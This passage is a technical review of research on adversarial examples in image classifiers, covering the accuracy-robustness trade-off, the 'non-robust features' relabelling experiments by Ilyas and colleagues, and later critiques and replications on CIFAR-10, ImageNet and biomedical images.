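$$s(x) = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10001} x_i$$

and the classifier answers +1 when it is positive. If the label is +1, the faint inputs typically add up to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, which contributes 18 to the score. The strong input usually contributes another 2.94.

| Example with label +1 | From the strong input | From the faint inputs | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
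| Unmodified | +2.94 | +18 | +20.9 |
| Strong input reversed, from +1 to −1 | −2.94 | +18 | +15.1 |
| Every input lowered by 0.06 | +2.77 | −18 | −15.2 |
| Every input moved by 0.06, up or down at random | about +2.9 | about +18 | +20.9, give or take 0.4 |

Completely reversing the strong input leaves the answer unchanged, but lowering every input by 0.06 reverses the answer. The attack can't be detected from any single faint input, because a shift of 0.06 is small compared with the input's standard deviation of 1. The random changes in the last row are the same size but mostly cancel out.

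The contrast depends partly on how we measure the size of a change. The largest change to any single input is 33 times smaller in the attack than in the reversal, but the attack has a greater Euclidean length, 6 compared with 2. Even by Euclidean length, the classifier is more sensitive to the faint inputs. Its score moves by 6 points per unit of length when all the faint inputs shift together, and by 2.9 points when the strong input changes.

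This classifier is right 99.95% of the time on unmodified examples but about 0.5% of the time under the attack. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time in both cases.

### The price of the last few points of accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If an attacker shifts only the faint inputs, by 0.06 against the label, those of an example labelled +1 have exactly the same distribution as those of an unmodified example labelled −1. A classifier therefore can't distinguish an attacked +1 example whose strong input is correct from an unmodified −1 example whose strong input is wrong. Following the strong input classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

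Let $b$ be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong input, and $a$ the share of cases without conflict in which it contradicts all the evidence. Then

$$\text{error on unmodified examples} = 0.95\,a + 0.05\,b$$
$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = 0.05\,a + 0.95\,b$$

Conflicts make up 5% of the unmodified examples and 95% of the attacked ones, so each point of robust accuracy gained from following the strong input costs a nineteenth of a point of ordinary accuracy. If the error on unmodified examples is at most $\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $19\delta$. For a strong input that is right with probability $p$, the general bound is

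$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 95% under attack, and using the strong input alone achieves this. The limit falls to 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy and to 19% at 99%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they follow from the distribution of the examples and hold for every classifier.

A second theorem covers training a linear classifier when the faint inputs are slightly stronger (means of at least 0.04 here). Ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy on unmodified examples and under 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives every faint input a weight of zero. An attacker whose budget is at least twice a faint input's mean can make that input indicate the wrong class on average, so any weight on it would raise the adversarial loss. The resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without an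 attack, for any budget below 1.

In this example, a change that fools one classifier should also work on others. Every classifier trained for accuracy on this task will use the faint inputs, regardless of its training samples, so the same shift will cause errors in all of them.

### Accuracy and robustness on real pictures

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier withstood attack better than the adversarially trained one. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, accuracy rose and robustness fell. Some of the weak correlations may be due to chance in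 a finite training set, so this experiment does not prove that all the weakly correlated pixels carry real information.

For deep networks, they measured the cost of adversarial training directly. On CIFAR-10, with L-infinity budgets, the results were:

| Budget in training and attack | Correct, unmodified | Correct, under attack | Standard network under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 92.20% | – | – |
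| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing unmodified pictures into each training batch moved the 8/255 network along the same trade-off, to 84.72% and 37.56%. Adversarial training does not always lower ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, training with a budget of 0.1 gave an ordinary accuracy of 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for the standard network. When training pictures were scarce, adversarial training improved accuracy, presumably because the perturbed pictures acted as extra data.

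*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off among 18 ImageNet classifiers. Its fitted curve implies that fooling a network with 80% accuracy takes about half the L-infinity distance needed to fool one with 70%. The networks also differ in design, so the curve alone cannot show that higher accuracy makes networks easier to fool.

The leaderboard figures suggest that the trade-off on CIFAR-10 is weaker than in the two-signal example. The best robust network, helped by synthetic training pictures, comes within about one point of the standard network's accuracy on unmodified pictures. Extra data could not have brought the two so close in the two-signal example. The comparison favors robust training, since the robust network is larger and learned from far more pictures, but it suggests that the loss of accuracy in 2018 was partly due to too little data and networks that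 were too small. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a related proposal by Preetum Nakkiran, that robust training loses accuracy when the available classifiers are too simple. The loss of accuracy persists in practice, though. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats it as a common problem, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still explains it with a task that has many weak, normally distributed features.

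Networks could use faint predictive patterns even if the trade-off is not inevitable. If a dataset contained a robust cue and a faint one that each predicted the label perfectly, ordinary training might use the faint cue and produce a vulnerable network, even though a network that ignored it would be equally accurate.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, a team that included Tsipras and Santurkar, turned this idea into a claim about photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. How furry a picture looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to people. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful to degree $\rho$ if it correlates with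 the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful to degree $\gamma$ if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here, inf is the lowest value an attacker can reach. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second even with $\gamma = 0$. An attacker can therefore make the feature point away from the label on average.

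The two-signal example contains both kinds. With a budget of 0.06, the two quantities are:

| Feature | Correlation with the label | The same under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong input | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One faint input | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sum of all the faint inputs, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The figures follow from a formula that Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives for features that are weighted sums of the inputs. An attack lowers the correlation by the budget times a measure of how strongly the feature responds to small changes. For an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ and weights $a$ that give the feature a variance of 1,

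$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] - \epsilon\sum_i |a_i|$$

The sum of the faint inputs is the most useful of the three features and also the easiest to reverse.

Ordinary training takes no account of this difference. A classifier in this framework adds up features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. In its simplest form, the training loss is

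$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Only a feature's correlation with the label matters in this formula. A feature that correlates at 0.95 lowers the loss more than one at 0.90, even if people can't see it and an attacker can reverse it. The adversarial loss replaces $x$ with the worst permitted $x+\delta$, so a non-robust feature raises the loss instead of lowering it.

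A "useful" feature is predictive on average, but it can still be wrong about a particular picture. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks.

The definition also covers features that do not fit the idea behind it. Goh showed this by mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. One such mixture adds the strong input to a rescaled sum of 10,000 inputs that are pure noise. It correlates with the label at 0.64, entirely because of the strong input, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by shifting the noise. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though no faint pattern in it predicts anything. One of the MIT experiments, described below, distinguishes such mixtures from faint patterns that do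 predict the label.

### Training pictures with only robust features

If standard networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, a training set without those features should give a more robust network, even with ordinary training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They proceeded as follows on CIFAR-10:

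1. They trained a robust network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5. The activity in its last layer before the scores served as the list of features that it uses.
2. For each training picture, say of a cat, they picked another training picture at random, regardless of its class.
3. They changed the random picture by gradient descent, in 1,000 steps, until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer as the cat.
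4. They labelled the result "cat" and added it to a new training set.
5. They trained a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures.

The random starting picture matters because its features are unrelated to the label "cat". Features that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in that picture and so should not predict the label. The procedure resembles the later search for metamers, which also matches activity in one layer. As a control, the team built a second set the same way, using a standard network as the filter.

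| Training | Correct, unmodified | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Same, starting from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, pictures filtered by the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

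A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered pictures was thus substantially robust, although it never saw an adversarial perturbation during training. Up to 2,500 steps of projected gradient descent and a different kind of attack did not lower its accuracy much further. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the robustness did not come merely from the pictures encoding the original network's weights. Whether ordinary training makes a network vulnerable therefore depends at least partly on the pictures it learns from.

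Because a robust network shaped the filtered pictures, they carry over some of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all of it. With a budget of 0.25, accuracy was 77% on the filtered pictures used for training, 62% on new filtered pictures and 48% on ordinary test pictures. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. Their network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual 8/255, where the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

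### Training on pictures with apparently wrong labels

The filtering experiment largely removed non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which only non-robust features were meant to be useful for predicting the correct label. For each training picture, they chose a target class and used projected gradient descent to perturb the picture, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then changed the picture's label to the target class and trained a new network on the relabeled pictures.

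They chose the targets in two ways. In one dataset, they gave each picture a random class, so one dog might become "ship" and the next "bird". In the other, they moved every class to the next one on the list, so all dogs became "frog", all cats "deer" and all trucks "airplane". To a person, both datasets look like ordinary photographs with labels that are mostly wrong in the first and always wrong in the second.

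The new networks then had to label unmodified test pictures with their true classes. Restricted ImageNet, the second collection in the table, groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed towards random targets, relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
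| Perturbed towards fixed targets, relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing at random among the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives 10% accuracy. A network that had learned only from the visible objects in the fixed-target set would do worse, because it would label every dog a frog. The actual network labelled dogs correctly far more often than chance, even though every picture of a dog in its training set carried the label "frog". It must have learned to recognise dogs from the perturbations added to pictures of deer, which were labelled "dog".

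The two-signal example shows how this can work. Take every example, shift its faint inputs by 0.06 against its label, and give it the opposite label. In the new training set, the faint inputs agree with the new label, while the strong input contradicts it 95% of the time. The best classifier for this set therefore turns the strong input's weight around:

$$s'(x) = -2.94\,x_1 + 0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10001} x_i$$

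An unmodified example with label +1 typically scores −2.94 + 18 = +15.1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier is right on 99.4% of unmodified examples, even though it counts the strong input as evidence for the wrong class.

Suppose instead that the first network was vulnerable because of an accident of training, such as a large weight on an input that is pure noise. The attacker would change that input, and a new network could learn to use it. But the input would predict nothing about unmodified test pictures, so the new network would do no better than guessing on them. It did do better, so the perturbations must have changed something that also helps to classify ordinary pictures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make this comparison the core of their argument in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

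The fixed targets avoid a weakness of the random ones. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, but the attack moves it slightly towards the target each time. This creates a small correlation that a new network could use. With fixed targets, the feature only falls from +1 to 0.9 on a cat relabelled as a dog, so it still indicates a cat and misleads the new network. The same reasoning rules out Goh's mixtures, because the attack would reverse only their useless part. The predictive part would stay attached to the wrong label, and a network trained on them would fail.

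As a control, the team computed the perturbations with a robust network instead. A new network trained on the resulting pictures reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The 25.2% is above the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that small changes to robust features can teach a network something. With fixed targets, the new network mostly learned the shifted labels from the visible objects. It assigned 65.5% of test pictures to the next class on the list. The network trained on a standard network's perturbations did so for only 16.2% and classified 43.7% correctly. It therefore relied more on the perturbations than on the objects, although both were present in every training picture.

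Accuracy was similar on a newly collected test set, CIFAR-10.1 (55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones), so repeated use of the old test set does not explain the result. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target procedure to biomedical images and concludes that they contain such features too.

The experiments show that perturbations from a standard attack carry information about the classes that generalizes to new images. They don't show how much of a standard network's accuracy depends on this information when it is trained on correct labels. The 63.3% is the accuracy a network can reach by learning from perturbations of one size computed on one other network. Those perturbations may bring out only some of the non-robust features or exaggerate a few of them.

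### Why perturbations transfer

If different networks learn the same non-robust features from the same kind of pictures, a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should also affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-target dataset computed with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on unmodified pictures, which indicates how well it picks up the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each architecture in the ordinary way and counted how often the ResNet-50's adversarial pictures fooled it. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool.

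Five data points is a small sample, and some other property of an architecture could raise both figures. Nakkiran (2019) provides further support in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which built perturbations that do not transfer between networks and found that a new network trained on images containing them did not learn the classes. The account would also explain why perturbations computed on a standard network barely affected Mądry and colleagues' robust network, which presumably makes little use of the features those perturbations reverse.

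### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a task in which vulnerability has an exact mathematical description. Pictures of the two classes come from normal distributions with opposite means and the same spread:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\;\Sigma)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. A direction in which the classes differ only slightly gets a large weight if the data hardly vary along it.

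Suppose there are two inputs, the first with mean $\pm 1$ and standard deviation 1, and the second with mean $\pm 0.05$ and standard deviation 0.02. Their weights are $1/1^2 = 1$ and $0.05/0.02^2 = 125$, and the log-odds are $2(x_1 + 125\,x_2)$. A positive example with both inputs at their means scores 14.5. Moving the first input from 1 to −1 lowers the score to 10.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Moving only the second input, by only 0.1 from 0.05 to −0.05, lowers the score from 14.5 to −10.5 and reverses the answer.

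The attacker's budget uses Euclidean distance, so the change of 2 counts as twenty times as large as the change of 0.1. The classifier in effect measures changes in standard deviations, a scale known as the Mahalanobis distance. On that scale, the change of 2 is two units and the change of 0.1 is five. The classifier is vulnerable because a change that is small in Euclidean distance can be large in Mahalanobis distance.

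The first theorem in the analysis makes this precise. For an attacker who pays a penalty, with weight $C$, for larger perturbations, the attack raises the average loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\Big)^2 - d$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, and $C\sigma_i$ must exceed 1. If the total variance is fixed, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With two directions and $C = 2$, it is 6 for variances of 1 and 1, but about 36 for variances of 1.4 and 0.6.

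Another theorem describes adversarial training with an L2 budget. For small enough budgets, and with a slight simplification of the problem, training keeps the true mean but replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, and $\lambda$ is smaller for larger budgets. Training acts as if the data varied more than they do, especially in the directions where they vary least. With $\lambda = 10$ in the two-input example, the weight of the second input drops from 125 to about 0.5, while the weight of the first drops only from 1 to 0.84. The robust classifier mostly stops using the second input, which alone identifies the class correctly in 99.4% of cases.

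This two-distribution model resembles boundary tilting. Tanay and Griffin attributed the most severe tilting to overfitting, but overfitting cannot be the cause here because the classifier is derived from the exact distributions. It puts weight on the low-variance direction because that direction predicts the label.

Results on normal distributions need not apply to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on a simple two-class task with normally distributed data, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker whose perturbations leave almost all the training data mislabelled. The same does not hold for CIFAR-10. The evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features therefore comes from the relabelling experiments, and the theory shows how such features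 would produce the vulnerability.

### Claims that the MIT team did not make

Despite its title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* allows in a footnote that adversarial examples can have causes other than the reversal of a predictive feature. The footnote mentions Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool a network without containing anything that helps to classify new pictures. Engstrom and colleagues repeat the point and list overfitting and high-dimensional geometry among the possible causes. They claim that repairing such faults would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because a network without them would still learn non-robust features if these helped it to predict the label.

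They also do not attribute the vulnerability to the data alone. A dataset can contain a useful non-robust feature that some architectures can learn and others cannot.

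## From 2019: tests of the non-robust features account

The relabelling experiments did not show whether all adversarial perturbations carry information about the classes, how much the visible content contributed, or what the faint patterns consist of. In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published short comments on the MIT paper, with replies from its authors, and later researchers took up the same questions.

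### Perturbations that teach nothing about the classes

An attack that follows the gradient towards "airplane" may make a picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran looked for perturbations without such traces of the target class. The method uses the network under attack, $f$, and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the same design and training pictures but different random starting weights. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and target label $t$, the attack minimises

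$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term is small when $f$ gives the target label, and the second is small when the other ten networks still give the correct label. A change that pushes every network towards the label "aeroplane" lowers the first term but raises the second, so the attack tends to find changes that affect only $f$.

Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network that was not one of the ten, then used the same method to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment. The last two columns show how the network trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary test images. The "shifted" label is the class after the correct one on the list.

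| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives true label | Retrained network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

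Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made to attack, but almost never fooled other networks. A network trained on images with these perturbations learned the shifted labels from the visible objects and learned nothing about the true classes. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on the true labels was 33.4% with standard perturbations and 7.8% with Nakkiran's, below the 10% expected from guessing.

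Around the same pictures, then, the same network is vulnerable both to perturbations that reverse patterns predicting the label and to others that exploit a peculiarity of one set of weights, which Nakkiran calls a bug. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and added that Nakkiran's dataset fits the trend in their comparison of five architectures, where perturbations that a network learned less from also fooled it less often. Even so, the result means that a network without non-robust features could still be vulnerable.

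Nakkiran also pointed out a security risk that follows from the original relabelling result. Someone could perturb every training picture towards the next class and leave the correct labels in place, and anyone inspecting the training set would see nothing wrong. The network should then learn to attach each label to the wrong faint pattern. Going by the MIT figures and the symmetry of the labels, it would mislabel 43.7% of ordinary test pictures by one class, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

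### An objection to the definition

Nakkiran considers the MIT definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every collection of pictures has such features. For example, one can alter a function that measures how furry a picture looks so that it gives the opposite value for any picture no camera could produce. The altered function predicts the labels of photographs just as well, but an attacker can reverse its value by changing a photograph slightly into a picture no camera could produce.

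The relabelling experiments do not have this problem, for much the same reason that they rule out Goh's mixtures. A new network trained on perturbations that reversed the altered function would learn to recognise impossible photographs, which would not help it classify ordinary test pictures.

Nakkiran also built a task in which a network becomes vulnerable although the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black or all white, coded as −1 or +1, with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. A simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 examples, 10% of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test picture.

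To fit a wrongly labelled white square, the network has to classify it as black and almost identical squares as white, so its scores must change steeply between them. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Engstrom and colleagues note that the vulnerability does not arise in this task without label noise or overfitting. The task gives a clean example of a bug, but it does not show how much of the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs has the same cause.

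### How often ordinary attacks produce bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to sort individual adversarial examples into those that change predictive features and those that exploit bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their output probabilities. If a perturbation changes features that all such networks learn, the copies should respond too. Their score for a perturbed picture is

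$$\frac{\text{change in the copies' average output caused by the perturbation}}{\text{typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes}}$$

with both quantities measured as Jensen–Shannon distances, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score of 1 means that the copies respond as if the picture had changed class. A score near 0 means that they hardly respond, so the perturbation is probably a bug of the attacked network.

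The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a score below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights change slightly, and it does not perturb the images.

| L-infinity budget | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
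| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Most of the successful attacks on the standard network looked like bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none did at the usual budget of 8/255. SAM more than halved the share that looked like bugs at 1/255 and 3/255. However, changing the predictive features took an average perturbation of 0.013 of the pixel range for both the standard and SAM networks, compared with 0.051 for the adversarially trained one. SAM thus seems to remove bugs without making the learned features more robust, while adversarial training protects against both bugs and changes to the features.

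The table shows what one attack tends to find, and another attack could give very different shares, so the figure of 0.2% does not mean that bugs are rare at 8/255. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the target's score after the label changes, using whatever lowers the loss. With a large budget, it will therefore usually change features even where a bug would have been enough. Nakkiran's attack had the same budget and found perturbations without transferable features in 98.6% of cases.

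The score also depends on the assumption that a shared response indicates a predictive feature, but copies with the same design and training data could also share a fault. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum. As a second check, they took pictures perturbed by up to 16/255 and applied the small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes used in training. Standard adversarial examples kept their target label in 95.1% of cases. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it in only 3.9%, and the attacked network gave the correct label again in 85.7%. An example that keeps its target label after these changes probably uses something the network learned to recognise across many versions of a picture.

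### Visible cues in the relabelled pictures

The MIT team's random-target experiment gave higher accuracy than the fixed-target one, but slight changes to robust features could explain part of its success. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Each feature is a weighted sum of pixels for one class. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how far an attack can move them, and verified that they withstand perturbations with an L2 length of 0.25.

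Goh then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only these ten features. With random targets, it labelled 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, well above the 10% expected from guessing. With fixed targets, its accuracy was only 6.81%. Robust features therefore leaked into the random-target pictures, but in the fixed-target pictures they were associated with the wrong classes.

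Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the MIT result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so the leak may account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network could use robust features that ten weighted sums do not capture. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the fixed-target set partly because of this concern. The 43.7% accuracy from that set is therefore safer evidence for non-robust features.

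In another comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the experiment needed perturbations at all. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, so that it still made many mistakes, then labelled the training images with the network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 whose labels were wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

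Wallace interprets this as distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one from its outputs. The old network's mistakes contain information about the features it uses. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, for example, the new network can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

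Engstrom and colleagues agree that something like distillation happens in their experiment, but argue that this supports their account, because the new network can only do well on ordinary pictures if the features it copies are useful there. They also point to Nakkiran's pictures, which carry the attacked network's labels too. A network trained on those pictures learns nothing about the true classes, so matching an old network's answers is not enough for a new network to do well. But Wallace's result shows that learning from apparently wrong labels is not by itself a sign of *non-robust* features, since a green background is easy to see.

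### Biomedical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applied the random-target procedure to five collections of small medical images, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. The team used WideResNets and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and perturbed only the training images that the first network had classified correctly. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally regardless of size.

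The new network reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue samples, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in the X-rays, compared with 50% for guessing. The study reports no fixed-target version, so leakage of robust features may have contributed to the tissue result. The X-ray task has only two classes, so if the team always chose a target different from the true class, the targets were effectively fixed and the X-ray result is less open to this objection.

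The team also compared networks given ordinary and adversarial training, and tested both on images with artificial distortions such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Pictures | Training | Unmodified | Artificially damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue samples | adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

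The standard networks did better on unmodified pictures and, on every task except pneumonia, much worse on damaged ones. The team attributes the difference to non-robust features. This is plausible but not certain, because adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses. As on CIFAR-10, part of the lost accuracy may come from small networks and scarce data. The input pictures were only 32 × 32 pixels. Training on damaged pictures might have narrowed the gap, but the team did not do this.

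### Fragile parts of visible objects

The relabelling experiments treat robust and non-robust features as separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many of these features overlap. A non-robust feature might respond to an accident of the dataset unrelated to the object, or to a small part of the object, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker could alter that part without changing what people see, and the perturbation would look like noise even though the feature tracks part of a real animal.

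To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on relabelled pictures, where only non-robust features predict the assigned label correctly, and then tested the networks on pictures filtered through a robust network, where only the robust network's features should predict the label. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, a network trained with random targets would do no better than guessing. A network trained with fixed targets would do worse than guessing, because it would link visible features to the wrong class.

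The filtering networks had adversarial training with different L2 budgets. ImageNet-9 is a version of ImageNet with nine broad animal classes.

| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed targets | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
| Filtered, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Filtered, budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
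| Filtered, budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Filtered, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The fixed-target columns matter most because they control for the leakage that Goh measured. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is only one to four points above guessing, which is weak evidence, but on ImageNet-9 it is about twice the guessing rate. The filtered pictures evidently still contain fragile patterns that the networks had learned from perturbations. These patterns cannot come from the random picture where the filtering starts, because its content is unrelated to the label, so they must have entered along with the robust network's features.

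Crawford and colleagues found related evidence when they examined why ordinary training on filtered pictures gives so little robustness at 8/255. If the network's only remaining weaknesses were bugs, most successful attacks should have scored low on the team's measure, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The network had relearned non-robust features from pictures meant to exclude them. The team concludes that robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, so filtering the pictures cannot force a new network to use the whole combination instead of its fragile parts.

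Overlap between networks' features also affects how well perturbations transfer. Springer and colleagues attacked networks of several designs with perturbations of L2 length up to 2, computed on other networks. Perturbations meant to produce a particular wrong label mostly failed when computed on a standard network, but succeeded far more often when computed on a network with very slight adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of about 1/16. Such a network seems to have fewer peculiarities and to share more features with other networks. This fits Nakkiran's finding that a gradient mixes shared features with changes that affect only one network.

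If the overlap is common, the contrast between imperceptible noise and salient content is partly misleading. A network may respond to faint changes in the same whiskers that help a person recognise the cat, though it gives those changes far more weight than a person would.

### Usefulness under other training objectives

Everything so far concerns networks trained to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features also help networks trained in other ways. They tested three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

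- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion trains a network to restore pictures from random noise.

The team filtered training pictures through a robust and a standard supervised network, as the MIT team had done. This produced one set meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. They trained each kind of network on each set, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activity and tested the classifier on ordinary pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same method achieved with the original training pictures.

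| Training pictures | Labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust features | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust features | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust features | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

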